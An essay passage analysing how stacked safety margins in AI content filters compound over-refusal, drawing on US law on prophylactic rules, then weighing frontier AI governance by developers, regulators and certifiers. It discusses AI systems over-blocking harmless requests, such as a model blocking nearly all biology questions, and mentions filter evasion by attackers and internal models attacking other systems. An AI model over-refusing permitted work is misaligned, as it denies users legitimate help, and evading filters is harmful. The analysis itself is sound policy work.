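Several cautious decisions may affect whether a user gets an answer. A company's policy writers may choose a broad category to be safe. The engineers who build the classifier may then set a low threshold for blocking requests in that category, and the model may refuse some of the requests that remain. Each group may be adding its own safety margin without allowing for the others'.

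Suppose the right threshold for blocking is a 1% chance of harm. If the policy team makes it ten times stricter, and the engineers, mistaking that for the right threshold, make it ten times stricter again, the system will block requests with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, a threshold nobody chose. For a related reason, American judges have been suspicious of stacking one prophylactic rule on another.

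Layering filters can also block more harmless requests, even if no one changes a threshold. If three filters each block 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 14%. If each catches 80% of harmful requests, and their misses are also unrelated, together they catch more than 99%. Layering can therefore be well worthwhile, but real filters tend to make similar mistakes. Three filters that all react to the word "exploit" will stop many of the same security defenders, and an attacker who avoids the word may get past all three.

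A developer can reduce the problem by setting the total margin first and telling each team its share. It then has to test the whole system with real requests from legitimate users, because a team that measures only its own filter will not see the refusals that the other layers add.

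## How American law divides the power to make prophylactic rules

American lawyers have argued for sixty years about who may make a rule stricter than the standard it serves. The argument began with police interrogations and has spread to civil rights laws, share trading, air pollution and political donations. A rule-maker's freedom to make such rules depends largely on its branch of government.

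### The Miranda warnings

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling people to testify against themselves in criminal cases. For much of the twentieth century, judges decided whether to admit a confession by asking whether the suspect had made it voluntarily. They considered all the circumstances, including the suspect's character and the details of the questioning. The Supreme Court applied this test in about 30 cases between 1936 and 1964, but the line between proper and improper questioning remained hard to draw.

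In 1966 the Supreme Court held in *Miranda v. Arizona* that before police question suspects in custody, they must warn them that they have the right to remain silent, that anything they say can be used against them in court, that they may have a lawyer present, and that the state will provide a lawyer if they cannot afford one. If police leave out the warnings, prosecutors generally cannot use the answers to prove guilt.

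The rule is stricter than the Fifth Amendment because it excludes some confessions that nobody compelled. If the police forget the warnings, a court will exclude even the confession of a criminal lawyer who already knows them. The justices conceded that they might not have found the confessions before them involuntary under the old test. They refused to ask what each suspect already knew, reasoning that guesses based on age, education or past arrests could never be more than "speculation", whereas a warning is "a clearcut fact".

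The Court also invited Congress and the states to improve on its rule. It could not foresee what they might devise, so it did not insist on these exact warnings. But any substitute had to be at least as effective in telling suspects about their right to silence and in giving them a continuous opportunity to use it. Reducing coercion was not enough by itself. For example, filming every interrogation would help a judge spot threats afterwards, but it would not inform suspects of their right during questioning.

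### Congress tries to replace the warnings

In 1968 Congress passed a statute, section 3501, that made a confession admissible in federal court if the suspect gave it voluntarily. The judge had to consider whether the police had told the suspect about the rights to silence and to a lawyer, but no single factor was decisive. In effect, Congress had brought back the old test, with the warnings as one factor in it.

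The Supreme Court did not rule on the statute until 2000. Charles Dickerson, charged with bank robbery, had made a statement at an FBI office without receiving the warnings. An appeals court let prosecutors use the statement. It reasoned that because the Supreme Court had repeatedly called the warnings "prophylactic", the Constitution did not require them and Congress could replace them. Neither side would defend the statute in the Supreme Court, so the justices invited a law professor, Paul Cassell, to do it.

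The Supreme Court kept the Miranda warnings by a vote of seven to two in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000). Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion says that Congress may set aside rules of evidence and procedure that the Court makes for federal courts, unless the Constitution requires them, but may not set aside decisions that interpret and apply the Constitution. Rehnquist treated the warnings as a constitutional decision, mainly because the Court had always imposed them on state courts, where its only power is to enforce the Constitution.

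Cassell also argued that Congress had met the Court's test for a substitute. Suspects could by then sue federal officers for damages after misconduct during questioning, and he contended that this remedy and section 3501 together protected them as well as the warnings did. The Supreme Court agreed that remedies had improved but found the combination inadequate, because neither required police to tell suspects about their right to silence before questioning them.

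Justice Scalia, in dissent, argued that courts may disregard an Act of Congress only if it conflicts with the Constitution. The majority never stated that using a voluntary but unwarned confession violates the Constitution. Scalia thought it could not say so, because several of its members had joined opinions that assumed the opposite. In a 1984 case, police handcuffed a man in a grocery store and asked where his gun was before giving him warnings. The Court let prosecutors use his answer because public safety was at stake, although the Constitution allows no such exception for compelled statements. Scalia concluded that if breaking the warning rule does not violate the Constitution, the Court was claiming an "immense and frightening" power to expand the Constitution. *Miranda, the Constitution, and Congress*, a law review article, likewise doubts that the majority really answered whether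 the Constitution requires the warnings.

Scalia also denied that the warnings had made the law easier to apply. The Court had decided nearly 60 cases about them in 34 years, compared with 30-odd about voluntariness in the 30 years before. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Supreme Court chooses unusual disputes, and a rule can settle many ordinary interrogations while raising hard questions in borderline cases. But police and judges still had to argue about what counted as "custody" and "interrogation", so applying the clear rule still required judgment.

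### A right to exclude evidence but not to sue

A sheriff's deputy in Los Angeles questioned Terence Tekoh, a nursing assistant, without giving him the Miranda warnings, and Tekoh wrote a statement apologising for touching a patient inappropriately. Prosecutors used the statement at his trial, but the jury acquitted him. He then sued the deputy under a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who deprive them of constitutional rights.

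In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Tekoh. Justice Alito's majority opinion holds that *Miranda* warnings are prophylactic rules, so a police officer who omits them does not necessarily violate the Fifth Amendment. Alito then weighed the benefits and drawbacks of extending the rule to let suspects sue for damages. He reasoned that keeping unwarned statements out of a trial already deters police, so damages would add little. Damages claims would also make federal courts reopen questions that state courts had settled, such as whether Tekoh had been in custody.

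The Court had used the same weighing before, and sometimes it had widened the rule. For example, once police have told a suspect that he may stay silent, prosecutors cannot use his silence to discredit him.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the rule gives defendants a legal right to keep the statement out, and that this right is constitutional even though it serves to protect a deeper one. She pointed out that if a court wrongly admitted such a statement, an innocent person might spend years in prison, and winning an appeal would free them but not compensate them for that time.

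After these decisions, the Court can widen or narrow its own rule, and states must follow the rule. Congress can replace it only with something as effective. Alito called the authority that the Court claimed in Dickerson "bold and controversial" but left it in place. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, expresses doubt that today's Court would decide Dickerson the same way.

### Whether courts may go beyond the text they apply

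Strauss (1988) argued in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules* that the Miranda rule is not unusual. Much of constitutional law forbids more than an all-knowing judge would, because judges have to allow for officials' bad motives and for their own failures to detect them. For example, American courts strike down almost every law that restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses. A few of those laws might do more good than harm, but governments are tempted to silence their critics, and judges cannot reliably tell when that is happening. If Strauss is right, a critic who rejects the Miranda warnings just because they are prophylactic must also reject a lot of law that nearly everybody accepts.

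The opposing view is that courts have authority only to apply the Constitution. The law professor Joseph Grano defended this view in 1985, and Scalia relied on his work in Dickerson. Scalia also tried to show that most of the supposed examples are not prophylactic. He argued, for example, that courts protect some false statements about public officials because frightening people out of lawful speech itself violates the Constitution. He accepted one example as genuine, a 1969 decision that required judges to give reasons, based on the defendant's later conduct, whenever they imposed a harsher sentence after a successful appeal. The rule was meant to stop judges from punishing defendants for appealing, and Scalia thought the Court had no authority to make it either.

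Some of this disagreement is about labels, since lawyers can describe the same rule as a safeguard or as an interpretation of the Constitution. But in Scalia's view, whether Congress can change the rule depends on the label. His best argument is that voters cannot remove a mistaken constitutional rule by electing different legislators. Strauss's defenders can answer that deciding case by case is not neutral either, because a court that knowingly chooses a method under which it will miss more coerced confessions is also choosing how many violations to tolerate.

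### Prophylactic laws made by legislatures

Scalia's objection does not apply to legislatures, because making new rules is their job. Dorf writes in *Prophylactic Laws* that prophylactic laws are more common and less controversial than the prophylactic rules that courts make. One example is treble damages, which make a wrongdoer pay three times the victim's loss. The victim gets a windfall, but the penalty can make sense if wrongdoing is hard to detect. If victims catch and successfully sue one wrongdoer in three, treble damages make wrongdoers pay, on average, roughly the amount of harm they cause.

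Dorf also explains why a prophylactic law can be useful even when people regularly break it. On a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit, the police let many drivers go faster than 60. Even careful drivers vary their speed a little, so if lawmakers raised the limit to 65 to be more honest about what is enforced, the police would still have to allow some leeway above it, and everyone would drive faster. Dorf makes a similar argument about Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which forbids a military. Japan has "self-defense forces" that are a military in all but name, yet it might be more militaristic without the article.

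The same caution applies to a filter that attackers sometimes get past. Its failures do not prove that removing it would change nothing.

American states have a general power to make laws, but Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so courts can ask whether a prophylactic law passed by Congress exceeds those powers.

### How far Congress may exceed the Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to respect due process and equal protection, and it gives Congress power to enforce those duties by "appropriate legislation". In the 1990s the Supreme Court had to decide whether this power lets Congress forbid state actions that the Constitution permits.

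The Supreme Court held in 1990 that a neutral law does not violate religious freedom merely because it interferes with someone's worship. Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which required governments to have a compelling reason to substantially burden religion. When the Texas city of Boerne refused to let a Catholic archbishop enlarge a church, he challenged the refusal under the Act. The Federal Judicial Center's *City of Boerne v. Flores* explains that an appeals court thought Congress could protect religion beyond the constitutional minimum. In 1997 the Supreme Court disagreed and struck down the parts of the Act that applied to state and local governments.

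Justice Kennedy's opinion accepted that Congress may ban some constitutional conduct to prevent unconstitutional conduct, but required "congruence and proportionality" between the injury and the remedy. The law must target violations of the Constitution as the courts understand it (congruence), and its breadth must suit the extent of those violations (proportionality). Congress had found hardly any recent state laws passed out of religious hostility, yet the Act covered every kind of law at every level of government. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that the Court itself judges whether a law meets the test.

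Part of the Family and Medical Leave Act passed that test in 2003, in *Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs*. The Act gives employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave to care for a close relative. The Constitution gives nobody a right to such leave, and a state that refused it to everyone would be treating men and women alike. But Congress had evidence that states often gave women long maternity leave but offered men nothing similar, because they assumed that caring for a family was women's work. That assumption also made employers wary of hiring women. Giving both sexes the same leave weakened the incentive to discriminate, and the Court found the remedy limited enough to be proportionate. Nine years later, the Court refused to let employees sue states for damages under another part of the Act, which covers leave for an employee's own illness, because the connection to sex discrimination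 was too weak.

In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court applied the test to voting. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids states from denying or restricting the vote because of race, and the Court reads it as covering only intentional discrimination. In 1982 Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to also cover rules that leave minority voters with less opportunity to elect their preferred candidates. The Court held that Congress cannot enforce the Amendment by banning mere differences in effect, and it upheld section 2 only by reading it more narrowly.

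Challengers to an electoral map now need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. If they offer an alternative map, they must draw it without considering race, and it must serve the state's lawful aims, including partisan advantage, as well as the official map does.

The majority left Congress a little room to go beyond the constitutional ban, because challengers do not have to prove what legislators actually intended. Critics think almost none remains. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* describes the narrowed section as a "mere restatement" of the ban. The Regulatory Review's *A Voting Rights Catastrophe* (2026) objects that the majority applied the Boerne test to the Fifteenth Amendment without explanation. The opinion does cite an earlier remark that Congress has parallel powers under the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments, but that is weak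 support for such a large change.

When the Supreme Court reads a statute narrowly, Congress can normally respond by rewriting it. Roll Call's *Redistricting decision hamstrings potential congressional response* (2026) reports that Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor, doubts that Congress can directly override the redistricting decision, because the Court tied its reading to the limits of Congress's power. The Court therefore has the final say over how far Congress's rules may go beyond what the Constitution itself requires, as it does over its own Miranda rule.

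### When Congress gives the power to an agency

A regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it, so the statute's wording matters a great deal. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client was planning a takeover bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options before the bid became public and made more than $4.3 million. Ordinary securities fraud requires deception, such as secretly breaking a duty of trust, but the Securities and Exchange Commission had a broader rule for takeovers. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards an offer, people who know they have inside information from the bidder or its target must not trade on it, even if they owe no one a duty. A stranger who overhears two of the bidder's executives discussing the offer on a train and then buys shares in the target breaks this rule, even though he may not have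 committed fraud.

In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the rule as applied to cases like this one. The statute empowered the Commission to define fraudulent practices and also to "prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" them. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that a preventive measure typically covers more than the core misconduct it targets. The Commission also had a practical reason to write a broad rule, because prosecutors often struggle to prove how a trader got a tip and who broke a duty by passing it on. The Commission's case would have been much weaker if the statute had not included the word "prevent".

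In the Clean Air Act, Congress went further and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common air pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress decided that the agency should err on the side of health, and let the agency, which has the scientific staff, decide by how much.

Business groups challenged this arrangement after the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997. They argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power because the Act did not state how much risk was too much. The argument was serious because some pollutants may do a little harm at any level above zero, in which case science alone cannot determine where to set the limit. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court unanimously rejected it. Scalia's opinion read "requisite" to mean sufficient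 but no more than necessary, and held that this gave the agency enough guidance. It also held that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets the limits, although states may consider it when they choose how to meet them. In *Dickerson*, Scalia had objected to judges creating a safety margin themselves, but Congress had ordered this one.

Judges now defer less to agencies that claim such powers. Under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the *O'Hagan* opinion relied partly on that deference. The Court overruled the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If they conclude that Congress gave the agency discretion, they check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly.

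O'Hagan remains good law because the Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions. Statutory phrases such as "reasonably designed to prevent" and "adequate margin of safety" also appear to grant agencies discretion. But an agency that has only a prohibition to enforce, and claims an implied power to forbid related harmless conduct, is in a much weaker position than it was before 2024.

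### Adding one prophylactic rule to another

Courts have been most suspicious of adding one prophylactic rule to another in cases about political donations. In 2014 federal law let a person give a candidate up to $2,600 per election. That limit was already prophylactic, since most people who give more than that are not buying favours. A second limit capped a person's total donations to federal candidates at $48,600 over two years. Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, wanted to donate to more candidates than the second limit allowed, while staying under the first limit for each.

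The government defended the cap as a way to stop donors from evading the first limit, for example by giving to many political committees that would pass the money to one candidate. The Court struck down the cap in *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (2014). In the lead opinion, Chief Justice Roberts criticised the government's "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis" approach, reasoning that other rules already blocked the most likely ways around the first limit and that the remaining risk was too speculative. Justice Breyer replied in dissent that donors could still channel millions of dollars to parties and candidates. The Court used Roberts's phrase again in 2022, when it struck down a limit on using post-election donations to repay a candidate's loans to the campaign. The government had not identified any case of corruption through such repayments.

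These decisions allow the government to impose a second layer if it shows what that layer adds to those already in place. The justices were strict partly because the First Amendment protects political donations as a form of expression, but they have also applied similar reasoning to their own rules. In 2009 the Court abolished a restriction on questioning defendants who had asked in court for a lawyer, because it considered the three layers of protection built on Miranda sufficient.

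### What carries over to AI safeguards

These doctrines limit public bodies. The statute Tekoh sued under applies only to people acting under state law, and the Fifteenth Amendment restricts only governments. If Anthropic's filter blocks a biologist's question, the biologist therefore cannot ask a court to apply the Boerne test to the company. Scalia objected that a court with power only to apply the Constitution was adding to it. That objection does not apply to a developer, which writes its own harm standard, sells its own product, and can be cautious without anyone's permission.

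His objection matters when a statute sets the harm standard and a regulator wants a stricter filter. After Loper Bright, a court would look for words in the statute that allow one. Legislators drafting an AI law could settle the matter by authorising rules "reasonably designed to prevent" catastrophic harm, or could leave those words out if they wanted the regulator only to enforce the standard.

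Copying the Clean Air Act would be riskier. If judges treated blocked research as a cost of compliance, the regulator could not consider it. The benefit lost by blocking a harmless request would count as zero in the threshold formula, so even the slightest chance of harm would justify blocking a request. The word "requisite" would restrain the regulator somewhat, and the regulator might still be able to count a delayed vaccine as a harm to health. Congress could more simply order a margin and state that the regulator must weigh the harmless uses it blocks.

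The Boerne test also fits AI poorly in one respect, because courts applying it look for a record of past violations, and there is no history of mass-casualty attacks carried out with the help of AI models. Waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. A regulator could instead look at test results and failed attempts, and still ask whether the filter's breadth is proportionate to the danger they indicate. Similarly, although the strict review in the donation cases depends on the First Amendment, a developer can ask what each new filter adds to existing ones.

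The test for an equally effective alternative would be the easiest to borrow. A regulator, or a developer in its own frontier framework, could require a particular safeguard but accept any replacement that serves its purpose at least as well. Dickerson shows why the rule-maker needs to state that purpose. Suppose a developer proposes to drop a filter and instead review conversations afterwards and ban users who misuse the model. If the filter is meant to prevent repeated misuse, this might be enough. If it is meant to keep even one dangerous answer from reaching anybody, a later ban fails for the same reason that lawsuits could not replace the warnings. If the proposed replacement is another filter, the developer could test both on the same secret set of harmful requests and let attackers try to get past each of them. The new filter could pass even if it blocked far fewer harmless requests.

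Someone also has to judge whether a replacement safeguard is good enough. The Supreme Court wrote the Miranda warnings and then rejected the substitute Congress offered, so it was reviewing a challenge to its own work. A developer that wants to remove an expensive filter has the opposite bias, because it gains if the cheaper replacement passes. An outside tester would be more credible in either case.

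People fought so hard over Miranda partly because a constitutional rule is very hard to undo. A developer can undo a safeguard almost at once, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its hidden limits on AI research within days of launching Fable 5. Users therefore have less to fear from an overcautious developer than citizens do from an overcautious court, at least if the developer listens to complaints. But unless a law or contract requires a useful safeguard, the developer can drop it just as quickly, and the people it protects may never find out.

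## The case for and against leaving it to developers

An AI company's managers can make a rule stricter than the standard it serves on their own decision, whereas an American court or agency first needs a source of authority. Whether managers should have this freedom depends partly on who they are, who can stop them, and how much anyone else can see.

### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out and interprets the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any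 deployment that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors.

The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. A second opinion is sensible here, because a company could excuse almost any release with that argument. The two officials propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto.

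OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

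Outsiders cannot easily check how such a procedure works in practice. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Most other companies disclose less in their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role, but Google DeepMind did not. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic's the highest. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, and predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.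 Still, the gap between the typical framework and the best available practice was widest on governance, and companies can name who makes the final decision without a scientific breakthrough.

Anthropic's policy is somewhat cautious when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. Since October 2024 the company has looked for a positive case that a model is safe enough, rather than accepting a lack of proof that it is dangerous. The current version recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for basic chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves its leadership to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

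Anthropic's policy is much less specific about safety margins. The company promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and to provide exemptions for trusted users. The policy sets no limit on how many harmless requests a filter may block, and it makes nobody responsible for checking. It calls for protection across a wider range of uses once a model crosses the threshold for developing new biological weapons, but Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 even though it had not concluded that the model had crossed that threshold. The breadth of that filter was therefore a management decision that the policy neither required nor limited.

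### What developers know and what they disclose

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they have the relevant information. To choose between a narrow filter and a wide one, someone has to estimate how many of the extra requests the wide filter would block are harmful. The developer can examine its own traffic, test unreleased classifiers and look inside the model. A regulator relying only on published reports would be guessing.

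But a developer can share its information without giving up its role. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. The developer's knowledge is still a reason to involve it in the decision, but it becomes a weaker reason to exclude everyone else once others can see the same evidence.

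The public sees much less, because Anthropic removes sensitive material from its Risk Reports, including trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. It promises to note each redaction and to try to explain it briefly. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

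Some of this secrecy protects the public, but it also protects the company from criticism. An outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves, so it matters that the reviewers examine the redactions as well as the report.

### Speed works in both directions

Developers can also act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic replaced its hidden limits on AI research within two days of launching Fable 5, and a legislature would probably have needed longer than that to schedule a hearing.

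Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that companies update their models almost weekly and that legal definitions have already fallen behind. Several definitions of an advanced model relied on features such as the amount of computation used in training. They would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly among the most capable systems available but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training.

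However, a company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can strengthen one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

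Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful company may lose its ability to do safety research. But a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are ahead and pausing looks foolish, because that is when the company will want to be released from it. If a company keeps its pledge only while it still agrees with the reasons for it, the pledge is a rule of thumb in Schauer's sense.

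Competition puts pressure on every developer, including those with good intentions. Being first brings customers and talented staff, and a company's lead may be only a few months. Developers can make decisions quickly, which is valuable when a filter is obviously broken, but the same pressure might lead them to weaken a filter that works because it costs them money.

### Whose product and whose risk

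A company may usually set terms for its own product. No law entitles a biologist to Fable 5's help, just as no law requires a hardware shop to sell fireworks. This is a good reason to let developers be stricter than the law, but a poor reason to let them be laxer, because a shop that may refuse to sell fireworks still may not sell them to children.

Even the right to refuse gets weaker when customers have few other suppliers. An annoyed customer can complain or switch to a competitor, but the people a filter is supposed to protect, who might die in an attack, can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription. Market pressure therefore comes mostly from people who want looser filters.

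The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's partial answer, since its trustees do not represent investors. But the people at risk do not choose the trustees, and the company has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that its stock market debut raised $81 billion.

Developers can also go beyond the law without asking permission. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices the law does not require. Anthropic likewise uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. This freedom is valuable because a legislature cannot foresee every danger, and a company can block a new kind of misuse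 within a day of finding it.

But developers can be free to exceed a legal minimum even if somebody else sets it. A defender of full developer authority also has to argue that developers will choose adequate protection when nobody makes them.

### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's recent decisions provide some evidence on that point. On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures. The one concerning deployment was that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei explained that the company had found its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

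The six-week delay that made the headlines was a separate measure, in which Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of building its next model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the main reasons as better alignment and better protection of the model's weights against theft. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

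Anthropic decides when to end the release pause. Amodei tied that decision to a standard for the classifiers, but the quoted passage gives no score they must reach and no date for reviewing them. An outsider could not tell whether the company had ended the pause because the classifiers had improved or because a competitor had launched something better.

The delay to training was even harder to assess. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell it from a normal gap between models, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would reveal it if the delay were fake. The embedded evaluators could establish more reliably whether the delay was real, but only if they are free to publish what they find.

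Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise makes it harder to argue that investors always punish caution, although the share price of a company that went public eleven days earlier can move for many reasons. The rise also makes the delay weaker evidence of self-sacrifice.

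OpenAI's restraint followed a serious failure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI acted before it was sure about Astra, as a precautionary developer should, but it had not prevented the break-in.

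Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have doubts about their managers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would put profits first. The sources were anonymous and the article does not give the number of employees with doubts, so we cannot conclude from it that they are a majority.

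Even if a developer knows its model best, its researchers hold most of that knowledge while executives make the decision, which complicates the argument from knowledge. Under Anthropic's policy, staff criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust along with the report, usually after the decision. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but that channel is less useful to a researcher who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion.

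Both companies defended themselves to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic is right about internal models, which can break into other companies' systems without any customer's help. A pause in public release therefore addresses only part of the danger.

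These episodes are good evidence that developers will sometimes delay a product for safety, but much weaker evidence that they delay long enough. Anthropic does not argue for leaving the matter to companies; in its policy, it recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety improves to match.

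### Whether strict rules protect incumbents

Critics often suspect a commercial motive when a leading company asks for regulation. If a law copies the company's existing safeguards, it can carry on as before while newer firms struggle to comply. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the familiar charge that Amodei stokes fear to slow competitors, and sees a genuine sense of obligation instead. Either view of his motives is hard to prove, and neither would establish whether a rule he proposes would entrench his company or save lives.

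Looking at what compliance costs is more useful. If a law required a team of biologists and security testers costing $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the team, while a start-up with $20 million would spend everything it had. If the law instead required monitoring that added 20% to computing costs, a small company that did little computing would pay little. The charge is therefore more convincing against requirements with a high fixed cost.

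The argument is also convincing when a law requires something that a rival's business model makes impossible. A rule that every advanced model must have a working filter could amount to a ban on open-weight models, which compete with closed ones, because their users can remove any safeguards. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the additional risk, but accepted that this could change.

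Company policies can shape law. GovAI notes that frontier frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. But legislators can reduce the advantage this gives incumbents. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and the FRONTIER Act would do so by covering only models above a computation threshold. Ball warns that a fixed threshold will cover more and more firms as the technology spreads. Exempting companies by size would also be dangerous if a small firm built a model that could help with a biological weapon, so it would be safer to base exemptions on what the model can do.

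Amodei's other proposals also count against the charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and as opposing the weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. However, a rule can favour incumbents even if they are liable under it, so each requirement still needs a reason that would hold if the companies proposing it had no competitors.

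### Licensed private certifiers

Ball proposes a middle course between trusting developers and creating a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that certify AI companies. Companies could choose whether to take part. A certifier would check that each participating company met a heightened standard of care, meaning more precautions than the law normally expects. In return, the company would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when a customer misuses its model.

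Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for releasing the model with a carelessly built filter. An uncertified developer would have to defend its precautions in court, while a certified one could rely on its certificate. The hospital could still sue the criminal, who may be abroad or have no money.

The proposal has some advantages. Certifiers could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so a mistake by one would not bind the whole industry. Because they would assess companies instead of individual models, they could examine models used only internally. They could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. This would let a certifier reviewing safety margins compare several companies' filters on the same secret set of requests.

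The obvious danger is that companies will pick the most lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", and government supervision is the natural one, but it works only if officials can recognise a certifier that is too lenient before something goes wrong. That requires some of the expertise that governments lack, which was one reason for using private bodies. A reckless company could also decline to take part. It could still be sued, but that may not worry a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway.

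Amodei rejects the plan's central exchange, in which companies accept outside testing and get protection from liability. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he writes. Mowshowitz agrees, calling liability a vital tool but not enough on its own. Amodei also wants outside testing, by agencies or organisations they license, but he would make it compulsory and give companies nothing in return. Ball could answer that his protection covers only misuse by customers and goes only to companies that do more than the law normally requires. That distinction is fair, but the hospital would still lose its claim against the only party that could pay.

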